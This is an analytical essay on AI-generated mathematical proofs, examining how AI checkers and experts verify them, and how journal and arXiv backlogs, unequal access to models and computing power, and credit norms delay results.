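*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) measured how often AI checkers miss wrong proofs and fail to verify correct ones, using 21 First Proof solutions that experts had already graded. A model that read each proof caught eight of the ten wrong ones. The two it missed presented false mathematical facts in a rigorous-looking form. Sun then had an agent expand every step and justify each outside theorem it used. The agent caught all ten wrong proofs but failed to verify three of the 11 correct ones. In one case, it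 did not know that specialists in the field take a certain property of a group for granted. With only ten wrong proofs tested, the agent's true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%.

A larger test by Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, starts from the reader's workload. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are correct, *r* the share of wrong ones that the AI checker rejects, and *f* the share of correct ones that it rejects by mistake. For each correct proof that survives, an expert must read on average

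1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *f*))

candidates. Nie and colleagues built a checker in which one part proposes possible errors and another judges whether each is real and serious. On First Proof problems, the best version rejected 62% of the wrong proofs while rejecting no more than 5% of the correct ones. A single verdict from the same underlying model could not meet the 5% limit unless it passed everything.

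Putting these rates into the formula with Google's *p* of 31.5% gives 1.9 candidates to check per correct proof instead of 3.2. Only five of Google's 63 correct proofs were both new and on the intended question, so a new result would still take about 24 checks, compared with 40 without the extra checker. The real saving would probably be smaller, because Google's candidates had already passed one AI verifier and their remaining errors were presumably harder to spot. Nie and colleagues also set the threshold for rejection using problems with known answers, which a user with an open problem doesn't have. But they deliberately used weak models, and stronger ones may do better.

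An AI checker's approval is weaker evidence than a Lean proof. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), written by an economist, treats each error a model reports as a lead to follow up, and warns that a model's failure to break a claim doesn't certify the claim.

### Missing ability or adoption delay

One can argue that all the work of checking the proofs counts as adoption delay. Aletheia found the five proofs in December 2025, so a capable model already existed, but too few people were available to read its answers. Better use of the model would also have made the answers easier to check. Feng and colleagues had not given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's site, and they attribute most of the trouble over the problems' intended meaning to this.

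The argument that the models lacked ability rests on the expert time they required. Whether a model counts as able to produce a result depends partly on that time, and few people would have spent 160 expert hours on a proof that the right expert could easily have found. A mathematician who ignored the tools that winter because they produced mostly nonsense made a reasonable choice.

The case for blaming the AI's limited ability is stronger for wrong proofs, which took up 27 of every 40 checks, because no change in mathematicians' habits would have made those proofs right. The ten checks spent on misread questions mostly resulted from how people used the system, so they belong with adoption delay, although some arose from mistakes in Erdős's papers or on the website. Both causes contributed to the one or two checks spent on known results, since the model's output didn't mention that a solution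 existed and a better search beforehand might have found it. The shares of hours would be different. Wrong proofs probably took less than two-thirds of the hours, because the longest step was settling whether a result was new and what the question was intended to mean.

The division also changes with the date. From late April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro could prove about half of First Proof's lemmas, so at four hours a check, getting a correct proof took about eight hours of checking. Checking was well worth the time for a lemma that takes specialists weeks to prove, so any delay caused by unwillingness to check is adoption delay.

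Zhang and colleagues write that models became able to formalize at scale only very recently, so a mathematician who had to read a long AI proof line by line in the spring of 2026 had no quick alternative. That part of the delay also came from what AI couldn't yet do, even if the proof was correct. Formalization has been an alternative since September, though in the Poincaré case it cost $25,000 and took several months of preparation.

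The check on the one candidate that does pass belongs to neither kind of delay, because a human proof would need it as well.

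## Adding the time taken by preprint servers and journals

Once an expert has accepted a proof, the author writes it up and usually posts it on arXiv as a preprint, which anyone can read for free. Volunteer moderators look over each submission but do not check its mathematics. The author then sends the paper to one journal at a time. An editor may reject it after a quick look. Otherwise one or two unpaid experts, called referees, check the proofs, judge whether the result is important enough for the journal, and suggest improvements. The author revises the paper, the referees may read it again, and the editor accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the author starts over at another journal.

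The American Mathematical Society publishes a list of waiting times at mathematics journals each November. In lists from before 2025, the median time from submission to acceptance at many journals was about 6 to 18 months. Some journals then take more than a year to publish an accepted paper in an issue, usually because they have accepted more than they can print. These figures predate the surge in AI-assisted papers, and they leave out any time a paper spent at journals that rejected it.

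Journals are a poor place to look for AI's recent results. If refereeing takes a year, most of the AI-assisted proofs that authors posted in August 2026 will appear in journals in the second half of 2027, and anyone who counted only journal papers would date the surge in these proofs a year late.

### arXiv's volumes and limits

The preprint stage is much faster, but it is under strain. The table shows submissions to arXiv in all subjects. Most of the figures come from arXiv's notice about its new limits, Boboris (2026), *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The September 2025 figure comes from the Polish broadcaster RMF24, and the October 2026 figure comes from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

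| Month | Submissions, all subjects |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2025 | 26,646 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

Submissions rose by 30% in the year to September 2025 and by 51% in the following year. Growth also sped up during 2026. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado* (2026) reports 270,685 submissions from January to September, 30% more than in the same months of 2025. Without September, the increase was about 27%.

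Mathematics submissions to arXiv are growing faster than arXiv submissions as a whole. David Craven of the University of Birmingham counts 4,040 mathematics papers in January 2026 and 6,307 in August, a rise of 56% in seven months (Craven (2026), *Where will all the papers go?*). By Contaldi's count, monthly mathematics submissions had more than doubled from the previous year by September.

According to Xataka, 150 to 300 volunteers moderate arXiv, so each had an average of 135 to 270 papers to look at in September. The submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told 404 Media that a small proportion of authors take up much of the moderators' time with low-quality papers, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

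arXiv has responded by tightening its rules in steps, which Gault (2026) lists in the same 404 Media article. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science. In January 2026 it began to require an endorsement from an established author for every newcomer, where an academic email address had previously been enough. That change reaches mathematics too. Undergraduates were among those who solved Erdős problems with public models that winter, and a student with a new proof now has to find someone to vouch for them before posting it.

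The one-year suspension for unchecked AI text followed in May. According to ETV Bharat (2026), a moderator flags the paper, a section chair independently confirms the evidence, and the author can appeal. After the suspension, the author may post only papers that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted. Because refereeing then comes before the preprint, the author's results would reach most readers perhaps a year later than otherwise.

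Since 1 October arXiv has allowed each author to submit only two papers per calendar month. According to The Insider, rejected papers count towards the limit, and a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it. A separate limit of three papers under review at once has existed since 2024. Boboris calls the new cap a stopgap while arXiv works out good practice for authors who use advanced AI tools.

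Submissions still rose by 4% in October, slightly more than the average monthly rise of about 3.5% over the previous year, so the cap had no visible effect on the total. There was little reason to expect one in mathematics, because few of the authors that Jin and colleagues counted came near the new limit. Most of September's increase came from additional authors, whom a per-author limit does not affect. Co-authors can also take turns uploading, which lets a group of four post eight papers a month.

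The cap can delay the most prolific authors. Someone with six finished papers on 1 October cannot post the last two until December. Under the cap, one person would have needed 30 years to post the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October, but OpenAI put them on the code-sharing site GitHub instead. For almost everyone else, the preprint stage adds a few weeks at most.

### What happens if submissions double and referee hours do not

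Journals face a bigger problem, because a referee spends much longer on a paper than a moderator does. Suppose a field's referees can review 100 papers a month, authors submit 100 a month, and each paper takes six months to get a decision. Then 600 papers are awaiting a decision at any time. If submissions double to 200 a month while the referees' hours stay the same, that number grows by 100 every month. A paper submitted *t* months after the change has 600 + 100*t* papers ahead of it and waits 6 + *t* months.

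| Months after submissions double | Papers waiting | Wait for a paper submitted then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 6 months |
| 6 | 1,200 | 12 months |
| 12 | 1,800 | 18 months |
| 24 | 3,000 | 30 months |

To keep the wait at six months, editors must reject half of all submissions without sending them to a referee. If submissions grow by a factor *g* and refereeing capacity by a factor *c*, the share they must reject this way is 1 − *c*/*g*. For the growth Craven counted between January and August, that share would be 36%.

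The true share would be higher, because authors send rejected papers elsewhere. If every author tries exactly one more journal, editors have to turn away 71% of what they receive. Of the 200 new papers each month, referees get 59 and the other 141 go to a second journal, where referees get 41 more. The referees still read 100 papers, but the editors now handle 341 submissions.

Craven doubts that the supply of referees will even stay constant. Editors choose people they know, or search for people who have published in the area. He expects them to leave out authors they see as "LLM factories", so the remaining experts will get more requests and either accept too many or refuse more often. Mathematicians also referee partly because they need others to referee their own papers, and they get nothing in return for refereeing a machine's. If referee hours fell by a fifth while submissions doubled,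 editors would have to reject 60% of papers without sending them to referees, even before counting resubmissions.

All this assumes that journal submissions follow preprints. Craven expects the papers to reach journals a few weeks after arXiv, but some AI-written papers may never be submitted to one. Submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, have risen 42% since ChatGPT appeared. Its editors found that papers with more AI-written text were harder to read and more likely to be rejected, as Cohen reports in *AI is flooding peer review*. Mathematics may differ, since an author can have a proof checked by machine before submitting it. The doubling is a plausible forecast for mathematics journals, and authors will probably face longer waits in 2027 than the half-year to year and a half in the older lists.

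### What journals and repositories are trying

One response is to make authors say how they used AI. Springer Nature updated its AI policies in September, according to Research Information's *Springer Nature launches framework on use of artificial intelligence* (2026), and the compulsory statements that De Bie mentions are due by the end of the year. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that every journal and conference should urgently require detailed statements. The one in his own essay names the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the tasks he gave it, such as looking for legal precedents and compiling the bibliography. With that much detail, a referee could see which lemmas a model had proved and read those most carefully. But the paper would still take as long to read, so the statements do little to shorten the queue.

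Formal proofs could do more, because they take over the most laborious part of the referee's job. If checking correctness takes 60% of a referee's time and half of all papers arrive with a Lean proof that makes this unnecessary, the average report takes 30% less time. Referees can then handle 143 papers a month instead of 100, and editors need to reject only 29% unread instead of 50%. The referee would still have to read the formal statement, judge whether the result is new and interesting, and find out whether the written argument is the one Lean checked. Few authors can supply such proofs yet, and one for a long paper can cost thousands of dollars.

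AI screening is cheaper and already common. Tim Gehrunger, a postdoc at ETH Zurich, writes in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that many colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them. He and four co-authors had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and search for explicit counterexamples. The team verified the counterexamples and sorted them by severity.

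| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Clear intention, but the literal statement fails | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The last figure is based on two papers. At the earlier rate there would have been about eight, so the fall is unlikely to be chance, and the larger change in the first row supports this. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He adds that models may find it harder to spot errors in arguments that a model wrote, in which case part of the improvement would not be real. The method also finds only false theorems, so it would miss a true theorem with a broken proof.

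Screening of this kind would not save referees much work by itself. At the earlier rate, turning away every paper with a major error would remove 12 of the 200 monthly submissions in the example, and editors would still have to reject 47% of the rest unread. Screening would help more if referees trusted it enough to read faster, but the evidence on AI checkers in the previous section gives them only limited reason to.

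A more drastic approach is to keep AI papers that nobody has read out of journals. Craven asks why a model's output should go to a journal, since journals give out credit that people need for their careers and models do not. RMF24 reports that a new site, Hexagon, collects "pre-preprints", AI-generated papers that mathematicians have yet to verify and understand. Results there are public and searchable and don't take up referees' time, but they may never be read. Other venues limit the number of papers instead. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, points to new quotas per author at the machine learning conference ICLR and the journal TMLR.

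In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss the future of research. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends curated repositories that link to one another, new publication formats for databases and interactive work, and venues for clear exposition. It also recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that authors remain responsible for their claims even if software has checked them. It proposes that papers cite whichever account of a result helps the reader most, rather than automatically citing the first proof. The report leaves publication itself, along with undergraduate teaching, to a future summit, so it has no plan for the referee queue.

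### Whether the wait counts as part of the delay

If a preprint counts as output, journals add nothing to the delay, because the preprint comes out before refereeing starts. Grigori Perelman never sent his proof of the Poincaré conjecture to a journal, but other mathematicians worked through his preprints and accepted it. Craven calls arXiv the main way that mathematicians distribute results. He adds, however, that funders and promotion committees treat a paper without a journal's approval as worthless, so a young mathematician's job can depend on a referee's report.

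Mathematicians come to trust a result sometime between its preprint and its journal publication. An expert can check a preprint in their own field before relying on it, but mathematicians also use theorems from fields they do not know, and for those they have depended on referees. When the Leiden Declaration came out, Leslie Ann Goldberg, the head of computer science at Oxford, warned that errors would spread as people built new results on wrong ones, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. This reason to wait for a journal is much weaker for results with a formal proof.

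It is better to report the extra refereeing time caused by the flood of papers separately from both adoption delay and missing ability in the models, for readers who count only refereed papers. The extra time isn't adoption delay, because it comes from people adopting AI quickly. If every mathematician had started using GPT-5.5 Pro on the day it came out, the papers would have reached the journals sooner and the queue would have started growing sooner. The extra time isn't missing ability either, because the models had already produced the results.

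Digestion, the work of making a proof understandable, is harder to leave out. Some of it happens before the preprint is posted. Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, used AI to solve an open problem in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. After he verified the proof, he and his advisor spent three more weeks refining it until the key idea was clear, while he worried that someone else would publish first. If he had posted the raw proof, the preprint would have come out three weeks earlier, but its readers would have had to do that work themselves.

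If nobody checks a paper before it is posted or published, everyone who wants to use the result has to check it. Kevin Buzzard told RMF24 that he can no longer look through all the new papers each day without AI tools to pick out the good ones. The number of mathematics papers per working day rose from about 180 in January to 300 in August. Buzzard also said that hastily made papers explain things badly even when they are correct. Peter Woit of Columbia University made a similar objection to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. In L'Express' *IA : les mathématiciens déjà débordés*, he argues that many experts would have to spend months checking them, even if they were all true.

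How long mathematicians take to understand a proof depends more on the kind of proof than on its importance. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) relays from the Guardian Geordie Williamson's comparison of two of Alpöge's results. Mathematicians quickly understood the Jacobian counterexample, which showed that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. A month later, a huge advance on Hadamard matrices came with no indication of how Alpöge had reached it. These matrices are square grids of 1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to each other. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis would fill about 250,000 pages, and hundreds or thousands of experts are trying to understand it. Jon Keating of Oxford wonders whether mathematics will come to resemble particle physics, where hundreds of researchers interpret a result together.

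Mathematicians need time to understand human proofs too, so only the extra time that an AI proof takes can count against AI. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, says in the same account that the AI proofs she has examined bury their ideas, and that companies train the models to find answers rather than to help people understand them. To the extent that she is right, the extra time is due to the models' lack of ability, because a model that explained its proofs well would shorten it and wider use of the present models would not. Mathematicians could shorten the rest by spending more time rewriting AI proofs. Few have had much reason to do so, because universities hire and promote people mainly for new theorems.

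## Checking who had access to the models and the computing power

Mathematicians can be slow to adopt a tool only if they have access to it. In 2026 their access ranged from a free chatbot to running thousands of attempts in parallel, and AI companies kept their strongest models to themselves. The table uses OpenAI's levels of access because 60% of the papers that disclose AI use name an OpenAI system, according to a count by Jin and colleagues.

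| Level of access | Price | What a mathematician can run |
|---|---|---|
| Free chat | Nothing | Short exchanges, with a cap on use and usually without the strongest models |
| Ordinary subscription (ChatGPT Plus) | $20 a month at its launch in 2023 | More and longer exchanges |
| Top subscription (ChatGPT Pro) | $200 a month | The strongest public model, which may think for hours about one question |
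| Programmatic use | Pay per use, about $12 per First Proof lemma with GPT-5.5 Pro | As many parallel attempts as the budget allows, organised by a scaffold |
| Unreleased models | Not for sale | Nothing, unless the company offers access |

The $200 monthly price of the top subscription comes from IBTimes UK's *Experts Warn OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists*. In programmatic use, the mathematician's own program sends questions to the model. At $12 an attempt, $200 covers about 17 attempts, so a mathematician who makes more than that each month pays less with the subscription.

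The plan may decide whether an attempt succeeds, as the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on First Proof's lemmas suggests.

### Who pays for the subscriptions

Of the 181 early-career mathematicians who told Brandenberger and colleagues how they pay for a subscription, 62% pay out of pocket, 23% have access through a department or university, 20% through an advisor or research group, and 12% get it free from an AI company. Respondents could choose several answers. At most 38% therefore have the whole cost covered by someone else.

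These figures leave out anyone who went without a subscription because of the price, and they don't separate the $20 plan from the $200 one. Unequal access to computing power was among respondents' most widely shared concerns, whatever their general opinion of AI. One feared that the job market would become a "class struggle" between those who can afford the most powerful models and those who can't.

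A year of the top subscription costs $2,400. Travel and research budgets vary a great deal, so suppose a doctoral student has $1,500 a year for travel and a professor has $10,000 a year for all research expenses. The subscription would exceed the student's budget by $900 but take only 24% of the professor's. One respondent put a postdoc's salary at $40,000 a year. A postdoc who earned that and paid for the subscription themselves would spend 6% of their pre-tax salary on it.

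However, trying a model on one problem doesn't take a year's subscription. One month costs $200, which most mathematicians in rich countries could afford if they expected a theorem from it. In those countries, the price therefore better explains why a student doesn't use the best model every day than why a particular result came months late. For a mathematician on $12,000 a year, a year's subscription would take a fifth of their income, and even one month would be a serious expense.

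### One person's attempts and a laboratory's

Suppose a mathematician with the top subscription makes three attempts a day at one problem, since a long answer can take up to three hours, and gives up after five days, or 15 attempts. A laboratory runs 1,000 attempts at once with the same model. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

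| Success rate per attempt | Mathematician, 15 attempts | Laboratory, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 14% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 63% |

On an easy problem, the mathematician does nearly as well as the laboratory. But when each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of success, the laboratory will probably find the proof in an afternoon, while the mathematician would need 67 working weeks to make as many attempts. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the laboratory had a better model.

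The laboratory's run costs $12,000 at $12 an attempt. A professor with a grant could buy the same run through programmatic use, but it may produce hundreds of plausible wrong proofs, too many to check by hand at four hours each. The professor would also need an automatic checker, such as a scaffold that writes proofs in Lean, which would raise the cost.

Some runs cost more than any professor could pay. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. One million dollars would pay for more than 400 years of the top subscription. OpenAI also used a model that nobody outside the company could buy, so a university with the same budget could not have repeated the run. The same advantage may explain part of the gap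 between public and internal systems in First Proof's February round.

### Where the users are

If money limited the use of AI, we would expect that use to be concentrated in rich countries, and to a large extent it is. Jin and colleagues divided credit for each paper with substantive AI use equally among its authors and assigned each share to the author's country. The United States has 33.7% of the total, China 32.9%, the United Kingdom 7.7%, Switzerland 5.5%, France 4.5%, Canada 4.2%, and all other countries together 11.5%.

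They also measured concentration among the 744 universities on these papers with a *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if every university has the same number of papers and approaches 1 if one university has nearly all of them. For example, four universities with 1, 1, 1 and 17 papers have a coefficient of 0.6. Over the whole period, the coefficient is 0.606 for universities and 0.449 for individual authors. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology has the most papers (35), followed by the University of Science and Technology of China (34), Stanford (33) and Peking University (31).

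The concentration does not prove that money is the cause. These universities employ many mathematicians and publish many papers of every kind, and the count doesn't compare each one's AI-assisted papers with its total. Likewise, if the United States and China also wrote two-thirds of all mathematics papers, they would be using AI at the average rate. Strong departments may also have more people who can teach newcomers to use the tools, or more combinatorialists, whose problems suit the models.

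The monthly coefficients rose from 0.291 in April to 0.471 in August, but the gap may not have widened. When there are few papers, most universities on the list have exactly one, so the coefficient is low. It tends to rise as papers accumulate, even if access stays the same. That is also why the coefficient for the whole period is higher than for any single month.

The figures for China also suggest that location was not a complete barrier. China accounts for about 560 of the papers with substantive use, but DeepSeek, the only Chinese provider among the four most common, appears in just 80 of the 3,575 papers that disclose AI use. Many authors in China must therefore have used American models.

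In Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026), Alice Barbora Tumpach, a mathematician affiliated with Lille University, proposes that every paper state which resources its author had. In her own statement, she reports a temporary position and no professional AI account. Such statements would provide better evidence by letting researchers compare mathematicians in the same field and kind of job who had different access to AI.

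### Programmes that widen access

OpenAI has the largest programme. At the end of July 2026, in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, it promised free accounts to 10,000 researchers that summer and 100,000 through 2027, across the sciences, mathematics and engineering. The accounts include training and access to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, then the company's strongest public model. Applicants must work at a degree-granting institution with a high level of research activity, and each may invite up to four collaborators from the same institution. Collaborators count towards the total, so if every applicant invited four, the first 10,000 accounts would go to 2,000 applicants and their 8,000 collaborators.

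IBTimes UK describes the recipients as faculty and postdocs, so a doctoral student may depend on an invitation. The rules also favour people who already have the most resources, since a lone mathematician at a teaching college can't get a free account and may have no grant to pay for a subscription. Critics quoted by IBTimes UK see the offer as a way to tie scientists to OpenAI's products before the free period ends.

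There is little evidence yet of what the accounts have achieved. Disclosed substantive use reached 14% of mathematics papers in August, but it was already rising steeply before the programme opened, and the count ends about three weeks after the opening. OpenAI reports that the heaviest fifth of users in each field devote nearly 7% of their requests to tasks that would take a person at least four hours, compared with 3.5% for their peers. But people with ambitious projects have more reason to use the models heavily, so this does not show that more access leads to more ambitious work. A better test would be to compare universities that narrowly met the eligibility rule with similar ones that narrowly missed it.

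Other programmes are smaller or slower:

- On 15 October 2026 the Simons Foundation, a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026) describes. It pays for workshops and similar events, and the companies give the researchers it supports access to models and computing power.
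- The Simons Foundation's *Utilizing the Full Power of Empire AI Request for Applications* offers two-year grants to 6 to 12 projects in mathematics and other sciences that use Empire AI, a shared computing centre for institutions in New York State. Each grant is worth $500,000 or $1 million, according to the University at Albany's *Simons Foundation*. Applications closed on 1 December 2026, so the grants cannot have affected any result of that year.
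- The AI for Math Fund pays for new tools and datasets, not subscriptions. Its first round gave $18 million to 29 of 280 applicants, as the Human Computation Institute, one of the winners, reported. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* requires winners to make their code and data open, so the tools can reach people who never had a grant.

The October summit at Harvard recommended lasting partnerships between universities, companies and government, guided by mathematicians and centred on trainees. Harvard CMSA suggests joint appointments, flexible leave and internships, which would let some people work temporarily inside a laboratory. It also recommends shared resources for large collaborations, and ways to contribute to mathematics without AI. Such ways to contribute would protect people without access but would not speed up their results. In June, the Leiden Declaration had already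 asked for measures to make conditions more equal between universities and companies, according to Scientific American.

Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London told a meeting at the Royal Society in the autumn of 2026 that no institution in Romania, where she was born, could apply to use the companies' models, and that most countries were in the same position. Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026), which relays The Observer's account, also reports that the Fields medallist Martin Hairer ruled out open models as a substitute because they can't compete with the best. That is true at the frontier, but open-weight models reproduced the whole argument about mock theta functions, so they are some help to a mathematician with a modest problem and no budget.

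### Models that exist but are not for sale

A free account gives access only to models that the company has released. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton was one of the first institutions in OpenAI's programme. But in October it said it did not endorse testing the hardest problems with proprietary models that the rest of the field cannot use.

*Access delay* should be counted separately from missing ability and adoption delay. It covers both withheld models and models on sale that a mathematician could not afford or was not eligible to use. When a company withholds a capable model, the ability exists, but mathematicians can't adopt the model yet. This delay is easy to miss because the ability date can be the day a company first used a model internally. Counting every month after that date as adoption delay would wrongly blame mathematicians for the time when the model was withheld.

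| Date | Event | Cause of the delay up to this date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | A company first uses a capable model internally | Missing ability |
| 1 June | The company sells a capable model for $200 a month | Access (withheld model) |
| 1 August | A department buys its mathematician an account | Access (price) |
| 1 October | The mathematician asks, and the model finds a proof | Adoption |

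In this invented case, the eight months after 1 February consist of six months of access delay and two of adoption delay. Without a separate line for access delay, all eight would count as adoption delay.

The middle rows matter less for a famous problem, because the delay ends as soon as anyone in the world asks a capable model. Thousands of people with subscriptions could have tried an Erdős problem, so one student's lack of money hardly affected when the answer arrived. Far fewer people could ask a specialised question. Tumpach watched a model solve a niche problem that she had thought only three people in the world could solve. If only three people know a question well enough to ask it, and none of them has an account, the price can explain the whole delay.

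A company can also shorten the delay by trying problems itself, but it chooses which ones to try and when. OpenAI said it tried its model on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one, Hindustan Times reports. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, contrasted this with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where a research board with scientific advisers decides who may use the collider. He asked why the companies should decide who gets these tools, and by what criteria.

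Companies may also be favoring people they know when they give access. *Getting Access*, a November 2026 post on Peter Woit's blog, repeats reports that a small group of American theoretical physicists was arranging preferential access to models and computing power at three laboratories. Woit also writes that another group of theorists was not sharing proofs that OpenAI had given it. The reports of preferential access are hearsay, and both cases concern physics. If Woit is right about the proofs, limited access can also delay a result that already exists, because only a few people can read it.

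Some withholding is unavoidable, since a company has to test a model before selling it. Bridson also accepts that some findings should stay secret, such as a method for breaking the encryption that protects online commerce. It is hard for outsiders to tell how long the delay lasts. OpenAI published Astra's first results on 1 August, and by October the model was public enough for First Proof to test it, a wait of less than three months. The public still could not use the model behind the Navier–Stokes result in early November, about eight weeks after OpenAI announced it. Both periods leave out the time between a model's first internal use and the announcement, which only the company knows.

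## Judging the effect of credit and authorship rules

How the profession gives credit affects whether mathematicians with access to a capable model use it and what they tell colleagues about it.

Credit for a theorem goes mainly to whoever proves it first. Joint papers usually list their authors alphabetically, so readers can't tell who contributed what. A proof earns more credit if the question is famous and others have failed to answer it. Harvard CMSA reports that proving theorems has for decades been the main measure of achievement in hiring and promotion.

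These rules work badly when a model supplies the argument, because the person who asked the question may have done very little. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a strip where mathematicians had been unable to exclude them. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human would have earned "an instant Fields Medal" for it (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). A proof also becomes a poorer sign of talent, and one respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues asked how hiring committees will recognise ability if AI can reproduce a candidate's papers.

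Credit could affect when results appear. Mathematicians might avoid AI because they get less credit for results found with it, use AI without saying so, keep their problems private, or rush to publish before an AI finds the same result.

### Avoiding AI to protect credit

There is little evidence that people avoid AI for the sake of credit. Some young mathematicians do feel a stigma. One told Brandenberger and colleagues that they were waiting for the profession to agree on what AI can do, so that they would no longer have to use it "shamefully" and alone. But this person already uses AI. Another, who found a model useless on a test lemma, expects to suffer anyway, because people now assume that everyone uses AI unless they can show otherwise.

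Several respondents describe the opposite pressure, to use AI. A doctoral student who avoids AI notices that students who use it have more publications and may look better to employers. Another respondent would prefer never to use it but fears being left behind, and a third has an advisor who expects heavy use. A fourth wrote up AI-discovered proofs in a couple of papers and calls them good for the CV, though nothing to be proud of.

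As long as committees count papers, the credit system mostly rewards young mathematicians for using AI. Fear of losing credit probably delays their adoption only a little, if at all, and less than wanting to learn or to enjoy the work does. Professors with permanent jobs need another paper less and may behave differently, but the survey did not include them.

### Using AI without saying so

The gap between disclosed AI use and the share of proofs that a detector flags suggests that many authors who use AI don't disclose it. In reply to De Bie's letters, some authors agreed to add a statement, so leaving it out may have been an oversight or a habit. He sometimes had to persuade people who had used no AI that this was worth stating. Some of the replies were AI-generated.

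Most of the authors never replied, and those with something to hide were presumably the least likely to, so the letters can't show how many authors conceal their use of AI on purpose.

Authors who don't disclose their use of AI can delay other people's theorems, though not their own. If a representation theorist proves a lemma with GPT-5.5 Pro in May and doesn't mention the model, a colleague with a similar lemma may keep working by hand until autumn. Those lost months are adoption delay. De Bie recommends that authors state which model they used, for which section or lemma, and whether they used it to explore, prove or review. He also wants them to disclose company funding and priority access to models. The colleague could learn what to try from a statement that detailed.

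### Keeping problems private

In a post quoted on Willison's blog (2026), Terence Tao warned that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can set off a massive AI effort to solve it. He wrote that the incentive may now be to stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science. He had also described good open problems as a resource that people are mining non-renewably.

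Some early-career mathematicians already behave as Tao feared. One respondent to Brandenberger and colleagues thinks it is no longer safe to put open problems or future directions in a paper. Another loves discussing ongoing work but has become afraid to after seeing collaborators' papers "killed" by simultaneous AI results, including the one on non-sofic groups. A third has lost the motivation for at least two projects on publicly known conjectures, since a model might solve one after the respondent has spent two months on it.

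Senior mathematicians seem to take the risk seriously. Applicants for academic jobs normally write a research statement describing what they plan to prove next. Harvard CMSA suggests that, during the transition, departments consider accepting statements without future plans.

Secrecy can greatly delay a result if few people know the question. Suppose a mathematician needs twelve months to settle a question of her own by hand. If she lists it in a paper in January, a stranger with a capable model may solve it by March. If she keeps it to herself, the answer arrives the following January, ten months later. Those ten months count as adoption delay because a capable model existed and nobody asked it. She avoids the delay if she privately asks the model herself. Secrecy therefore delays results most when mathematicians are also reluctant to use AI, and it has little effect on famous conjectures,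 which anyone can try.

Fear of leaks can produce that combination. One respondent has become less willing to share work and has never typed an original research idea into an AI, only general questions about proving technical conditions. No one has counted how many mathematicians do the same.

### Prime gaps and the hurry to publish

The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2, as 17 and 19 do. Mathematicians haven't been able to prove it, so they try to prove that infinitely many pairs differ by at most some number *N*, with *N* as small as possible. The table is based on Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026).

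| Date | Bound *N* | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 70 million | Yitang Zhang |
| 2014 | 246 | Several mathematicians, in steps |
| End of August 2026 | 240 | Julia Stadlmann |
| Three days later | 212 | Axiom Math, an AI company |
| Within days of Stadlmann's result | 186 | OpenAI, with GPT-6 Astra |

Stadlmann had spent about two years combining earlier techniques. She published at the end of August partly because word had spread that OpenAI might be working on something similar. Axiom Math then put her ideas into its automated theorem-proving system. Mathematicians told of the result thought 212 was close to what Stadlmann could have reached with more time and computing power. OpenAI had been studying large gaps between primes and also tried Astra on small ones. A Hacker News commenter said OpenAI's announcement came two days after her preprint.

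Credit goes to the first proof, so whether two years of work earned credit depended on a matter of days. If OpenAI had posted its proof of 186 first, a journal would have had little reason to publish a proof of 240. In Mint's summary of his account, Tao was relieved that Stadlmann had published before the problem was "contaminated", but feared for his discipline.

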